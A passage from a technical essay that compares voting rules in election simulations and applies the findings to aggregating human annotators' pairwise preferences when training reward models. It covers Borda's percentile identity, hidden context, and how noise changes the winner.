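| Instant runoff | 0.323 | 78% | 76% |
| Plurality | 0.486 | 68% | 62% |
| Random candidate | 1.502 | 0% | 0% |

Averaging had the lowest regret in all 144 settings, although it only tied with the other rules when there were two candidates. A later page on Smith's website, *Why we can't use humans to measure Bayesian Regret of election methods*, extends the claim to 720 settings. The page acknowledges that simulated voters are only as good as the models behind them, and recommends trying many models in the hope that some are realistic. The rules are ranked by average regret over simulated elections, and a different criterion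 can change the order. Worst-case analysis, for example, reverses the order of Borda and plurality.

The 144 settings are less varied than they seem. In the issue models, voters' positions are symmetric around zero, so every candidate has the same expected utility, whatever positions the candidate takes. Expected utilities are also equal in the impartial cultures and the two-response calculation. This equality makes losses per voter shrink towards zero as the electorate grows. With four candidates and uniform utilities, the regret of averaging works out at 0.0061 per voter in an electorate of 5 and 0.0011 in an electorate of 200. Plurality's regret also fell, staying between 5.6 and 5.9 times as large.

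### Why honest averaging still loses welfare

Averaging has no regret when voters report their true utilities, but Smith considers such reports unrealistic because one dishonest voter could decide any election by claiming an enormous utility for a candidate. Voters in the simulation therefore rescale their ballots, giving +1 to their favourite candidate, −1 to their least favourite, and scores in between to the others in proportion to utility.

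A voter with utilities of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1 for three candidates and a voter with utilities of 0.52, 0.50 and 0.48 both cast the rescaled ballot (1, 0, −1), although the first has twenty times as much at stake. Rescaling preserves only the relative sizes of the gaps between a voter's utilities. Differences in how voters use a scale cause a similar loss, but here the rescaling itself creates the distortion.

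With two candidates, rescaled averaging is the same as majority vote, and Smith's regrets imply an efficiency of 81%. The formula from the two-response case gives 82% for a large electorate with uniform utilities, because the gap between two candidates then has a mean of 1/3 and a mean square of 1/6, and the efficiency is $(1/3)/\sqrt{1/6}$. As candidates are added, the efficiency of averaging rises to 91% with three, 95% with four and 97% with five. The distance between a voter's best and worst candidate varies less from voter to voter when there are more candidates, so dividing by it discards less information. The efficiency of plurality falls from 81% with two candidates to 68% with five, because a first choice gives less information about a longer list.

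This may also explain a disagreement with Merrill, who reported an efficiency of 100% for every rule in two-candidate elections. Smith suspected a bug in Merrill's program. But if Merrill rescaled the utilities before calculating welfare, every voter would count equally and the majority's choice would be the best candidate by definition.

### Clustered voters and the case for Condorcet methods

In Smith's results, the Copeland rule and other Condorcet methods rank behind Borda. But Jameson Quinn, then a graduate student in statistics, ran simulations in which Condorcet methods came out at or near the top. The Center for Election Science, a voting-reform organisation, published Quinn's results. It defines Quinn's measure, voter satisfaction efficiency, in the same way as efficiency in the table above.

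Quinn's program first creates issues and sorts them into groups, which could represent social, economic and foreign policy. Within each group, it assigns voters to clusters one at a time. A new voter usually joins an existing cluster, with a probability proportional to the cluster's size, and occasionally starts a new one. This method, called a Chinese restaurant process, tends to produce a few large clusters and some small ones. A voter's cluster on social issues doesn't affect their cluster on foreign policy. Each cluster has a typical position, a spread around it and a level of concern about those issues. A voter's utility for a candidate depends on how close the candidate is to them on the issues they care about.

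In this model, the Center for Election Science reports efficiencies of up to 98% for Condorcet methods, 96% for score averaging, 95% for approval and 92% for instant runoff, compared with about 75% for plurality. STAR voting also reached 98%. It picks the two candidates with the highest average scores, then elects the one that more ballots score higher.

In the forum thread *Voter Satisfaction Efficiency*, Kearns (2017) asked why Condorcet methods did so much better in Quinn's simulations than in Smith's. Quinn argued that one of Smith's voter models was unrealistic because it made every election nearly a tie between all the candidates, which inflates the number of cycles, and the other because it produced almost no cycles. About 2% of Quinn's elections had a cycle. Smith agreed that Quinn's changes sounded like improvements.

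A low rate of cycles can only be part of the explanation, because electing the Condorcet winner can still lose welfare. The geometry of spatial models also matters. If voters are spread symmetrically around a centre, the candidate nearer the centre wins any two-way majority vote. In a round, bell-shaped electorate, that candidate also has the smaller average distance from the voters, so the Condorcet winner is the best candidate even though majority votes ignore how strongly voters prefer one candidate to another.

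Borda and rescaled averaging can miss that candidate because their results depend on where the other candidates stand. For example, suppose three voters stand at −10, 0 and 10 on a line, and each loses one point of utility per unit of distance from the winner. Candidate A stands at 2, B at −3, C at −18 and D at −20. A is slightly better than B, with a total distance from the voters of 22 against 23, and beats each rival by two votes to one. But B wins the Borda count with seven pairwise votes to A's six, because all three voters prefer B to both C and D, while the voter at −10 ranks A last. Rescaled averaging also picks B. It stretches each voter's utilities to run from 0 to 1, so the voter at −10 gives A a 0 and B a 1, even though that voter's distances from the candidates range only from 7 to 12. B's total is 2.72 and A's is 2. Electing B loses little utility, since B still achieves 94%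 efficiency, but a Condorcet method would elect A.

*Best voting systems in D-dimensional politics models* (Smith, 2008) set out to move beyond independent normal utilities. In a message to an election-methods mailing list, Smith reported a proof that, in a continuum model, Condorcet methods are asymptotically optimal and superior to score averaging. This result substantially qualifies the earlier finding that averaging won in every setting, though Smith warned that such results seem to depend sensitively on the exact definition of the model.

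Quinn also proposed making the results less dependent on the voter model by having the program sort the elections it generates into types. Nearly half are "easy", meaning that the Condorcet winner also has the most first choices. Another 9% are "centre squeeze" elections, in which the Condorcet winner has the fewest first choices among the three leading candidates, so instant runoff tends to eliminate that candidate. Quinn argues that changing the voter model mostly changes how often each type occurs and has less effect on how well a rule does within a type, though this is "not an iron law". If that is right, a developer could reuse the results for each type and estimate only how often each type occurs. Smith objected that the types overlap unless the program assigns each election to the first type that fits, that doing so makes the labels misleading, and that the types' real-life frequencies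 would be hard to measure.

*STAR Voting, equality of voice, and voter satisfaction* (Wolk, Quinn and Ogren, 2023) uses a revised clustered model to compare seven rules in 10,000 simulated elections, each with six candidates and 5,001 voters. STAR and Smith/Minimax, a Condorcet method named after a different Smith, had the highest efficiency. Results were broadly similar with an impartial culture, with spatial models of two and three dimensions, and with 3, 9 or 12 candidates. The seven rules did not include Borda or plain score averaging, so the paper does not show whether either is less efficient than a Condorcet method. Wolk declares a conflict of interest as director of a group that campaigns for some of the rules tested. Quinn's early simulations came before the campaign for STAR and, according to the paper, Quinn had hoped they would favour a different family of rules.

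### Fifty-four rules and six kinds of voters

Green-Armytage and colleagues tested whether rankings of voting rules stay the same when the voter model changes. They compared 54 rules in three-candidate elections, with voters generated in six ways.

Two sources are surveys in which respondents rate politicians on a numerical scale. The first is the Politbarometer, a regular poll of German voters. The researchers took 610 of its polls from 1977 to 2008 and treated every set of three politicians in a poll as an election, with the ratings as utilities. This gave 126,637 elections. They did the same with the American National Election Studies, which uses a scale from 0 to 100, and obtained 847 elections.

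The other four sources are mathematical, each with 99 voters and 30,000 elections. Two are spatial models, one with a single dimension and one with eight. The third is an impartial culture. The fourth, the impartial anonymous culture, makes voters resemble each other. It works like an urn that starts with one ball for each of the six possible rankings. To set each voter's ranking, the program draws a ball and returns it with another of the same kind, so rankings drawn early become more common.

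For each rule, the researchers counted how often honest voting elects the candidate with the highest total utility. This success rate treats electing a slightly worse candidate the same as electing a much worse one, but they report that a measure based on the amount of welfare gave similar results. They also counted the elections in which some group of voters could change their ballots and get a result they all preferred. The table shows the results for the German polls. Minimax picks the candidate whose worst head-to-head defeat is smallest, and Condorcet-Hare uses instant runoff when there is no Condorcet winner.

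| Rule | Picks the best candidate | Open to manipulation |
|---|---|---|
| Averaging of raw scores | 100% | 82% |
| Averaging of rescaled scores | 95.5% | 30% |
| Borda | 95.4% | 38% |
| Approval | 95.4% | 28% |
| Minimax | 95.2% | 15% |
| Condorcet-Hare | 95.2% | 2% |
| Instant runoff | 94.5% | 2% |
| Plurality | 90.3% | 23% |
| First choice of a random voter | 51.8% | 0% |

Apart from raw averaging, the leading rules are within half a percentage point of each other. The 126,637 elections reuse the same respondents and politicians many times, so they provide less evidence than that many independent elections would. Differences this small are therefore a weak basis for choosing a rule.

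Some voting rules award one point for a first place, none for a last place and from zero to one point for a second place. Plurality awards nothing for a second place, and Borda awards half a point. A rule that awards a full point elects whoever has the fewest last places. In all six sources, success rates are highest at some intermediate value and fall towards both extremes, so a rule should make some use of second choices.

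The order of Borda-like points rules and Condorcet methods varies by source. In five sources, the best rule based on rankings is a Borda-like points rule, although in the American data it ties with two others. In the one-dimensional spatial model, every Condorcet method beats every points rule. Green-Armytage and colleagues cite a theorem by Apesteguia, Ballester and Ferrer (2011) that some points rule always yields the highest expected welfare of any rule based on rankings. The theorem does not extend to the spatial model because its proof assumes that all utilities are independent draws from one distribution, as in an impartial culture.

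Across the 54 rules, success rates from the two surveys and the eight-dimensional model correlate with each other at 0.95 to 0.99. The correlation between the one-dimensional model and the impartial culture is only 0.47. A few very poor rules that do badly everywhere may account for much of the high correlations, so these correlations don't establish that the order of rules with similar success rates is stable.

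Green-Armytage and colleagues give less weight to the two outlying models. The impartial culture predicts closer elections than real ones. In the one-dimensional model, only the two candidates at the ends can be anyone's last choice, which contradicts real rankings of politicians. But they accept the one-dimensional model for choices along a single scale, such as how much to spend on a project. These could include choices between responses that differ mainly in length, which is one of the main sources of disagreement that Zhang and colleagues found among annotators. The one-dimensional model may be more relevant than the others for such responses.

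### Does an average yardstick favour averaging?

These studies define the best candidate as the one with the highest average utility, so raw averaging is bound to win when the same linear formula converts every voter's utilities to ballots. Green-Armytage and colleagues use such a formula for the German polls, where raw averaging scores 100%.

In *Range voting*, Smith defends judging rules by lost utility, defining the best outcome for society as the one with the highest total utility. Smith calls the alternative, measuring how often a rule picks the Condorcet winner, a contrivance that guarantees victory for Condorcet methods. The same criticism would apply to lost utility if voters reported their true utilities, because that measure would then guarantee victory for averaging.

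Smith gives a better reply in a later paper, *The Best Rank-Order Voting System versus Range Voting* (2008), which derives the best possible rule when many honest voters have independent, normally distributed utilities. With three candidates, the best rule based on rankings is Borda. The best rule based on rescaled ratings differs slightly from averaging them, so averaging does not come first even when rules are judged by lost utility, the measure it is meant to minimize.

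Subtracting each voter's mean utility does not affect the result. The remaining utilities have a size, which is how much the voter cares overall, and a shape, which is how the utilities compare with each other. For normally distributed utilities, size and shape are independent, so a rescaled ballot, which shows only the shape, gives no information about the size. The best rule therefore weights all voters equally by dividing each voter's utilities by their standard deviation. Smith's voters instead divide by the difference in utility between their best and worst candidates, which gives up to 15% more weight to voters who consider two of the candidates equally good or equally bad.

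As in the two-response case, efficiency in a large electorate equals the correlation between the true utilities and the numbers that a rule adds up. For three candidates this gives:

| What the rule adds up | Efficiency |
|---|---|
| True utilities | 100% |
| Utilities divided by each voter's standard deviation | $\sqrt{\pi}/2 \approx 88.6\%$ |
| Utilities divided by each voter's best-to-worst distance | 88.5% |
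| Borda points | $3/(2\sqrt{\pi}) \approx 84.6\%$ |
| First choices (plurality) | 73.3% |

Nearly all of the loss from rescaled averaging comes from missing information about the size of voters' utilities, and a better formula for combining the ballots recovers only 0.1 percentage points. Rescaled averaging leads Borda by about 4 points, compared with 15 for raw averaging. Only a rule that receives the true utilities is guaranteed to lose the least utility. Once voters rescale, the result depends on the voter model, and Condorcet methods lose the least in the spatial models where the Condorcet winner is the best candidate.

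Critics can also reject average utility as a goal. *Asset or approval voting =?= sortitional selection* (2013), an online discussion of voting methods, includes the argument that most people will never give up majority rule for Bayesian regret, with the example of a candidate whom 55% prefer but who might lose because of how the other 45% feel. Simulations cannot settle this objection, because it concerns what a rule ought to achieve. In some models, average utility also cannot distinguish the options. *In Silico Voting Experiments* (Laslier, 2010) describes a model in which voters divide a fixed sum and each cares only about their own share. Every division has the same average utility, so every rule has zero welfare loss, however unequal the division it picks.

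### Strategic voters

All the figures so far assume honest ballots. Smith also simulated voters who believe two candidates are the frontrunners, give the maximum to the one they prefer and the minimum to the other, and then fill in the rest of the ballot. Quinn tested several mixtures of honest and strategic voters. The table compares the results, using Smith's setting with 20 voters and uniform utilities. A dash means the published summary has no figure.

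| Rule | Smith, honest | Smith, strategic | Quinn, highest | Quinn, lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score averaging | 97% | 79% | 96% | 84% |
| Borda | 91% | 53% | – | below 0% |
| Condorcet method | 85% | 43% | 98% | 86% |
| Instant runoff | 78% | 39% | 92% | 79% |
| Plurality | 68% | 39% | about 75% | – |

In Smith's simulation, averaging still performs fairly well when voters exaggerate, because they rarely have to reverse an honest preference. With five candidates, strategic voters put two candidates in the wrong order on only about one ballot in 15. They move the other scores to the ends of the scale, which turns averaging into approval voting.

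Borda is far more vulnerable to strategic voting. To hurt a frontrunner, a voter has to rank that candidate last, which moves weaker candidates up. If many voters do this, a candidate everyone expected to lose can collect enough points to win. This is how Borda could do worse than picking a winner at random in Quinn's simulated elections.

Smith proves that under this strategy several Condorcet methods, including Copeland's, elect the same candidate as plurality and instant runoff, apart from ties. The winner is whichever frontrunner the majority prefers. But Smith's program picks the frontrunners without regard to merit, so strategic plurality amounts to a majority vote between two random candidates. Smith also tested that procedure as a separate rule, and the regret matched to three decimal places. Much of the fall in the table therefore comes from assuming that voters rally around two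 arbitrary candidates. Quinn's voters learn who the frontrunners are from simulated polls, and the losses are smaller. Quinn's assumptions also have weaknesses. In *Simplified VSE graph* (2017), Quinn explains that the strategy for instant runoff is designed for a voter who expects nobody else to be strategic, so an electorate in which everyone uses it is unlikely.

Comparing how rules perform with strategic voters also doesn't show how many voters would be strategic under each rule. That number could affect the ranking, since in Smith's figures Borda with honest voters (91%) beats averaging with strategic voters (79%). Smith concedes a similar point about Condorcet methods, which would beat averaging if their voters mistakenly believed that honesty was the best strategy while voters under averaging exaggerated.

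Two of the studies therefore measure the opportunity or incentive to vote strategically. Green-Armytage and colleagues find that manipulation is possible in 82% of the German elections under raw averaging and in only 2% under Condorcet-Hare, which they consider the best compromise. They don't measure how often voters would attempt it. Wolk and colleagues change the ballots of a group of voters one at a time until the result changes, then measure the last voter's gain or loss as a share of the gap between that voter's favourite and an average candidate. The most rewarding strategy gains 14% under plurality, 10% under approval, 3% under instant runoff and 2% under STAR. Under Smith/Minimax, none of the strategies they tried produced a gain on average.

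### From voters to annotators

The largest differences in these studies involve plurality, which a developer cannot apply to ordinary preference data because annotators never choose from the full list of responses. With labels on pairs, the main choice is between Borda and Copeland. Borda does better than Copeland by 4 percentage points in Smith's simulations with honest voters and better than minimax by 0.2 points on the German polls, but the order is reversed in the one-dimensional model.

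The election results also depend on complete ballots. Suppose a developer has 300 labels, each comparing two of 20 responses to one prompt. The responses form 190 possible pairs, so each pair has 1.6 labels on average, and many majorities consist of one person's opinion. The Borda score pools all the comparisons involving a response, about 30 each. In Smith's elections, the Copeland rule uses every voter's vote on every pair, so its 87% efficiency depends on far more data than a developer usually has.

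Rescaling needs complete ballots too, because voters must see every candidate before they can give their favourite the top score. Developers who average ratings therefore usually work with raw scores, so differences in how people use the scale matter more than in most election simulations.

Laslier describes a voter model that comes closer to pairwise labelling. The candidates have a true ranking, and voters make independent mistakes on each pair. Mistakes can be less likely when the candidates are further apart in the ranking. A voter may prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. The program tallies the votes on each pair and calculates Borda and Copeland scores from the tallies. This model is reasonable when annotators disagree only by mistake, but it leaves out annotators who want different things. It also still has every voter judge every pair.

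Smith added errors to a model in which voters want different things, after the political scientist Steven Brams questioned whether averaging would work with poorly informed voters. Each voter acted on utilities distorted by normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 0.99, several times the spread of the true utilities. With four candidates and 200 voters, the regrets correspond to an efficiency of 26% for averaging, 25% for Borda, 23% for Copeland and 20% for plurality. Without noise, averaging achieved 95% and plurality 70%. The noise left the order of the rules the same but shrank the gap between first and last from 25 percentage points to 6. With annotators this noisy, collecting more labels could improve the result far more than changing the rule.

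Strategic voting probably matters less among annotators, or at least takes a different form. Smith's and Quinn's strategic voters act on polls, but annotators usually don't know which responses are ahead or what other annotators have chosen. An annotator with an agenda can still mislabel pairs, as A's supporters could in the seven-annotator example. When the judges are programs, the developer may be able to rule out strategy. Smith makes an exception for "robot voters" and gives the example of 77 algorithms that try to match an image to one of 100 faces. If a common procedure based on past performance converts each algorithm's output into log-likelihoods, the developer can add them up without the rescaling needed for human voters.

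## One hidden difference between annotators: what comparisons cannot reveal

Election simulations vary many things about voters at once, so it is hard to tell which of them makes a rule lose welfare. Siththaranjan and colleagues built an environment that has only one difference between annotators and is simple enough to solve by hand. Each response is a number $a$ between 0 and 1. Every annotator has utility $a$ for a response below 0.8. For responses of 0.8 or above, half the annotators have utility $2a$ and the other half have utility 0. The reward model receives the responses but not which half an annotator belongs to. The researchers call such a missing variable hidden context. Other missing variables, such as the instructions the annotator was following or even the day of the week, would have the same effect.

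We call responses below 0.8 safe and the others divisive, and we call the two halves enthusiasts and sceptics. A divisive response has an average utility of half of $2a$, or $a$. Every response therefore has an average utility of $a$, and the best response is $a = 1$.

### Deriving the Borda score

Suppose that annotators compare without error, that a tie counts as half a win, and that the opponents are spread evenly between 0 and 1.

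Enthusiasts prefer a safe response to the safe responses below it, which are a share $a$ of all responses, but not to any divisive one. Sceptics prefer it to the same share and also to every divisive response, a further 0.2. Its Borda score is

$$\tfrac{1}{2}a + \tfrac{1}{2}(a + 0.2) = a + 0.1.$$

Enthusiasts prefer a divisive response to everything below it, again a share $a$. Sceptics rank it below nearly all the safe responses and tie it with the other divisive ones, which is worth half of 0.2. Its score is

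$$\tfrac{1}{2}a + \tfrac{1}{2}(0.1) = \frac{a + 0.1}{2}.$$

The Borda score rises to 0.9 as the response approaches 0.8, drops to 0.45 at 0.8, and recovers only to 0.55 at 1. Borda therefore picks a response just under 0.8, whose average utility is about 0.2 below the best available. It also gives the best response the same score as a safe response with a utility of 0.45. When Siththaranjan and colleagues trained an ordinary reward model on comparisons from this environment, its rewards closely followed the Borda score and departed from average utility, as the theory predicts.

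The Copeland rule makes the same choice as Borda, because every contest between a safe and a divisive response is a tie. If slightly more than half the annotators are enthusiasts, however, $a = 1$ wins every majority contest, so Copeland chooses it. Borda doesn't switch to it until enthusiasts exceed nine elevenths of the population, about 82%.

### Changing the stakes without changing a vote

The paper considers only enthusiasts with utility $2a$. The calculation here is original and extends this to utility $ka$, where $k$ is any number above 1. An enthusiast's utility for a divisive response is at least $0.8k$, which is more than for any safe response, and enthusiasts still prefer divisive responses with higher $a$. Sceptics are unaffected. Every annotator's full ranking stays the same, so no comparison changes.

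The average utility of the response $a = 1$ does change, to $k/2$. Borda's pick always has an average utility of 0.8, so its loss is $k/2 - 0.8$ when $k$ is above 1.6 and zero otherwise.

| $k$ | Best average utility | Borda's loss | Borda's efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 0.8 | 0 | 100% |
| 2 | 1 | 0.2 | 60% |
| 10 | 5 | 4.2 | −11% |

A random response has an average utility of $0.32 + 0.09k$. Once $k$ exceeds about 5.3, Borda's choice gives the annotators less utility on average than a random pick. Simulated results could therefore show Borda to be perfect or worse than chance on the same labels, depending on $k$.

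The designer also chose the sceptics' utility of 0. If it were $-m$ for every divisive response instead, their rankings would stay the same, but the average utility of $a = 1$ would fall to $(k - m)/2$. With $k = 2$, Borda's pick is the best response whenever $m$ is above 0.4. Borda does badly in the original environment because enthusiasts can gain a lot while sceptics' losses are limited.

### When comparisons recover the right order

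Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that Borda ranks responses by average utility under one condition on how annotators differ. Write a response's utility for a random annotator as its average plus a residual,

$$u(a, z) = \bar{u}(a) + \epsilon(a),$$

where $z$ is the hidden variable. The residuals must be independent across responses and have the same distribution for each. The difference between two residuals must also have some probability of falling arbitrarily close to zero on either side, which holds for bell curves and uniform distributions.

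The proof compares two responses, $a$ and $b$, where $a$ has the higher average. Their residuals have the same distribution, so $a$ beats any third response at least as often as $b$ does. When $a$ and $b$ are compared directly, the difference between their residuals is equally likely to favour either one, so the higher average makes $a$ more likely to win. Adding up the contests gives $a$ the higher Borda score.

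The argument about the direct contest also shows that a majority prefers $a$ to $b$, so the Copeland rule recovers the same order under this condition, and the two rules perform equally well with unlimited labels. A simulation that adds independent, identically distributed noise to a shared quality score can show which rule needs fewer labels, but not which handles real disagreement better.

The hidden-type environment breaks the condition in two ways. The residual is always zero for a safe response but $+a$ or $-a$ for a divisive one, and a single coin toss decides an annotator's residuals for all the divisive responses. The unequal spread alone is enough to produce Borda's choice. If each annotator tossed a separate coin for each divisive response, the Borda score of $a = 1$ would be 0.525 instead of 0.55, and Borda would still pick a safe response.

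Siththaranjan and colleagues use three responses to show that a weaker condition, that the majority prefers the response with higher average utility in every pair, is not sufficient. A gives 60% of annotators a utility of 10 and the rest 0. B gives 90% a utility of 3 and the rest 1, and those who like A are all among the 90%. C gives everybody 2. The average utilities are 6, 2.8 and 2, and the majorities follow the same order, since 60% prefer A to B and to C, and 90% prefer B to C. But B has the highest Borda score, 0.60 against 0.57 for A and 0.33 for C, because its large win over C more than makes up for its narrow loss to A.

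Here the Copeland rule has no loss and Borda loses 3.2. If A's supporters value it at 3.5 instead of 10, the comparisons again stay the same, but A's average falls to 2.1 and B becomes the best response. Borda then has no loss and Copeland loses 0.7. The ranking of the two rules reverses when A's supporters value it at about 4.7, and the comparisons cannot show whether their utility is above or below that.

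### Why no other method can always succeed

Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that this problem extends beyond Borda. Any method that always gives the same output for the same comparisons must fail to order the responses by average utility for some population. The proof needs only two populations and two responses. Everyone has utility 0 for A. In one population, half the annotators have utility 3 for B and half have −1, so B is better by 1 on average. In the other, half have 1 and half have −3, so B is worse by 1. Half of each population prefers B, so even unlimited comparisons can't distinguish the two populations. Whichever response the method picks, it is the worse one for one of the populations, with a loss of 1. Tossing a coin gives an expected loss of 0.5 in both.

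The argument doesn't require an even split. As long as a finite group has at least one annotator on each side, either response could be the better one, depending on the annotators' utilities. Without further assumptions about utility, error-free comparisons determine which of two responses is better only when no annotator prefers the other one. In the hidden-type environment, comparisons still rule out most responses, because everyone prefers higher safe responses to lower ones and nobody prefers a lower divisive response to a higher one. They leave open only the choice between a response just under 0.8 and the response at 1.

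Even this depends on how the developer collects the labels. A forced choice hides the sceptics' indifference between divisive responses. If the sceptics answer at random, 75% of annotators choose the higher of two divisive responses, the same share as if a quarter of the population preferred the lower one. Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026) analyse this ambiguity in anonymous forced choices in *What Does Disagreement Mean?* An even split is equally consistent with annotators who all answer at random, with two camps that never change their minds, and with people who would rather have declared a tie.

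Because annotators' choices are noisy, vote shares partly reflect how strongly annotators prefer one response to another. *Distortion of AI Alignment* (2025) finds that noisy choices allow much better worst-case guarantees than error-free choices do. But Halpern and colleagues explain that vote shares still cannot identify the response with the highest average utility, even when there are only two responses, unless the chance of choosing a response rises linearly with the utility gap. If it did, the average chance would determine the average gap. The logistic curve flattens at both ends, so a very large gap changes the vote share only slightly more than a large one does.

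For example, with a choice sharpness of 1, A receives 60% of the votes if every annotator prefers it by 0.41. It also receives 60% if seven annotators in ten prefer it by 1.79 and the other three prefer B by 10. On average, A is better by 0.41 in the first population, but B is better by 1.75 in the second.

*Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany et al., 2025) likewise concludes that a developer cannot learn average reward from anonymous comparisons and needs some information about who supplied which label. Repeated answers from the same person are one source of that information. *How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?* (Aiyer and Shao, 2026) proves that a modest number of repeats is enough if choices are noisy and their sharpness is known. In the hidden-type environment, repeats would add no information about $k$,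 because each annotator always gives the same answer to the same comparison.

### Borda as an average of percentiles

Siththaranjan and colleagues also give an identity that explains which information Borda discards. For each annotator, let $F_z$ convert a utility into a percentile, the share of responses that this annotator ranks lower, with ties counting half. Then

$$\mathrm{Borda}(a) = \mathbb{E}_z\,[F_z(u(a, z))].$$

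Average utility is the same expression without $F_z$. Borda asks where a response stands in each annotator's own ranking and averages the answers.

In the hidden-type environment, the response just under 0.8 is at the 80th percentile for enthusiasts and the 100th for sceptics, for an average of 0.9. The response at 1 is at the 100th percentile for enthusiasts and the 10th for sceptics, for an average of 0.55. Raising an enthusiast's utility for the response at 1 from 2 to 10, or even to 1,000, would not change its percentile, which is already as high as possible.

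The effect on ordinary responses depends on how an annotator's utilities are distributed. If they follow a bell curve, raising a response's utility from average to one standard deviation above average moves it from the 50th to the 84th percentile, but raising it from two standard deviations to three moves it only from about the 98th to the 99.9th. Borda therefore gives too little weight to very high and very low utilities. If each annotator's utilities are instead spread evenly over a range, percentiles rise linearly with utility, so Borda ranks responses exactly as average utility does, provided the range has the same width for everyone. If the widths differ, Borda matches the rescaled averaging used in the election simulations, which also ignores how much each person has at stake.

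People other than intense minorities also lose from this. *The Limits of Preference Data for Post-Training* (Zhao, Dai and Awasthi, 2025) gives an example in which Borda passes over a compromise that is nobody's first choice. In one version, two voters value A at 1, C at 0.9 and B at 0, and a third values B at 1, C at 0.9 and A at 0. C has a total utility of 2.7, compared with 2 for A and 1 for B. Borda still chooses A, because C is in the middle of every ranking and so has an average percentile of 50, while A's is 61. Borda can't distinguish a middle option that is nearly as good as each voter's favourite from one that is nearly as bad as their last choice, despite its reputation for choosing compromises.

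### An intense minority

Siththaranjan and colleagues illustrate the problem with a hypothetical company that trains an assistant to help school students apply to college. The company asks its customers which answers they prefer, including whether they want to see information about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students. Most customers have high incomes and would rather read about something else. Training on their comparisons makes the assistant mention the grant less often. This slightly improves the answers for most users but seriously harms the students who need the information to see how they could afford college.

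In a formal version, 80% of users have high incomes. Including the information lowers each high-income user's utility by one unit and raises each low-income user's by $g$ units. This is the 80/20 population of the two-response case, where the minority's gain was 6. Including the information raises average utility when $g$ exceeds 4, but Borda and majority labelling leave it out whatever the value of $g$.

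A second problem is that the company's customers are richer than the students it may want to serve. If 40% of those students have low incomes, the information is worth including once $g$ exceeds 1.5. Recruiting a representative panel would correct the proportions, but 60% of the panel would still vote against the information. The company therefore needs a better rule for combining votes as well as a representative panel.

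The example makes it easy to side with the minority because the reader knows what the grant is worth to that group. Siththaranjan and colleagues also warn that catering to whoever has the most extreme preferences could be dangerous. The percentile limits a group's influence equally whether the group has an urgent need or an extreme demand that would harm others.

### Which utility models favour Borda

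Apart from those with identical noise around a shared quality, the models most favourable to Borda draw every utility independently from one distribution. When utilities are drawn this way, *On the Justice of Decision Rules* (Apesteguia, Ballester and Ferrer, 2011) shows that the best rule based on rankings gives each position points equal to its expected utility and adds up each response's points. If an annotator ranks a response second, the best estimate of its utility is the average utility of second-ranked responses. Because the draws are independent, no other part of the rankings improves this estimate.

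If utilities are uniformly distributed, the expected utilities of the ranks are evenly spaced, so Borda's points are best. Boutilier, Caragiannis and colleagues prove the same result in *Optimal Social Choice Functions*. They also show, more generally, that some points rule is best whenever annotators are independent and the model treats all responses alike. Apesteguia and colleagues find that the best rule leans towards plurality when low utilities are more common than high ones, because the top-ranked responses are then far apart in expected utility. When high utilities are more common, it leans towards voting against the worst response.

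The correlation formula for large electorates shows how much Borda loses by using the wrong points when there are three responses, with one point for first place and none for last. These figures are again an original calculation.

| Distribution of utilities | Best points for second place | Efficiency of the best ranking rule | Efficiency of Borda |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 0.50 | 86.6% | 86.6% |
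| Normal | 0.50 | 84.6% | 84.6% |
| Density rising in proportion to utility | 0.57 | 85.1% | 84.9% |
| Exponential (long upper tail) | 0.33 | 76.4% | 75.0% |

Borda is never more than 1.4 percentage points behind the best possible ranking rule. For uniform utilities and $r$ responses, the formula simplifies to $\sqrt{r/(r+1)}$, which is 91% for five responses, the same as in Smith's simulation with honest voters. Borda does about ten points worse with the long upper tail than with the normal distribution, but nearly all of that loss comes from using rankings at all, and every other ranking rule has it too.

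These models favour Borda because they make every response equally likely to divide people. Rankings then contain no sign that a low percentile means mild disappointment for one response and serious harm for another. The models that count against Borda link the size of a gain or loss to particular responses, as in the grant example and in the hidden-type environment when $k$ is large. Chatbot responses probably differ in this way, since a refusal or medical advice can matter greatly to a few users, while a choice of format rarely does. A designer who wants to include such differences must choose their size and direction, and error-free comparisons cannot show whether that choice is right, however many labels are collected.

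## Short, medium or long summaries: how noise and sampling change the winner

Noisy votes partly reflect how much annotators care, so the winner can depend on how noisy the annotators are. We can calculate this effect in a simple example from Shirali and colleagues, where three equally common types of annotator judge a short, a medium and a long summary.

| | Short | Medium | Long |
|---|---|---|---|
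| Type A utility | 0 | 1 | 4 |
| Type B utility | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| Type C utility | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Average utility | 1.33 | 1 | 1.33 |

Suppose annotators make Bradley-Terry choices with a choice sharpness of 1. Between medium and long, type A picks medium 4.7% of the time, but types B and C each pick it 73.1% of the time. Medium therefore wins 50.3% of these comparisons. It also wins 50.3% of comparisons with short, while long and short tie.

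Borda and majority labelling both pick the medium summary, which has the lowest average utility of the three. Shirali and colleagues call this the promotion of mediocrity. The choice loses 0.33, a quarter of the achievable welfare. A random pick would do better, so both rules have negative efficiency, at −200%.

### The same utilities with noisier annotators

With choice sharpness $\beta$, medium's win rate against either rival is

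$$\tfrac{1}{3}\,[\sigma(-3\beta) + 2\sigma(\beta)].$$

The paper reports only the ranking at a sharpness of 1. The other figures here are original calculations from its utilities.

| Choice sharpness | Medium's win rate | Pick | Welfare loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 49.2% | Short or long | 0 |
| 0.5 | 47.6% | Short or long | 0 |
| 1 | 50.3% | Medium | 0.33 |
| 2 | 58.8% | Medium | 0.33 |
| No errors | 66.7% | Medium | 0.33 |

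Halving the sharpness from 1 to 0.5 removes the whole loss, even though the utilities stay the same. The logistic curve is almost straight near zero, so when votes are very noisy the result depends on the average utility gap, which favours long over medium by a third of a point. As sharpness rises and annotators become more consistent, type A is soon almost certain to vote against medium, while types B and C, whose preferences are milder, keep becoming more likely to vote for it. Medium takes the lead at a sharpness of about 0.96.

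These results assume unlimited labels. At a sharpness of 1, it takes about 100,000 comparisons with one rival for the medium summary's small lead to reach two standard errors. At 0.5, about 1,700 are enough to show that the medium summary is behind. A simulation with a few hundred labels would often get either result backwards by chance.

The units of utility matter for the same reason. The formula uses only the product of sharpness and utility gap, so rescaling these utilities to run from 0 to 1 while leaving the sharpness at 1 cuts the effective sharpness to a quarter. Medium's win rate then falls to 48.2%, and the pick changes.

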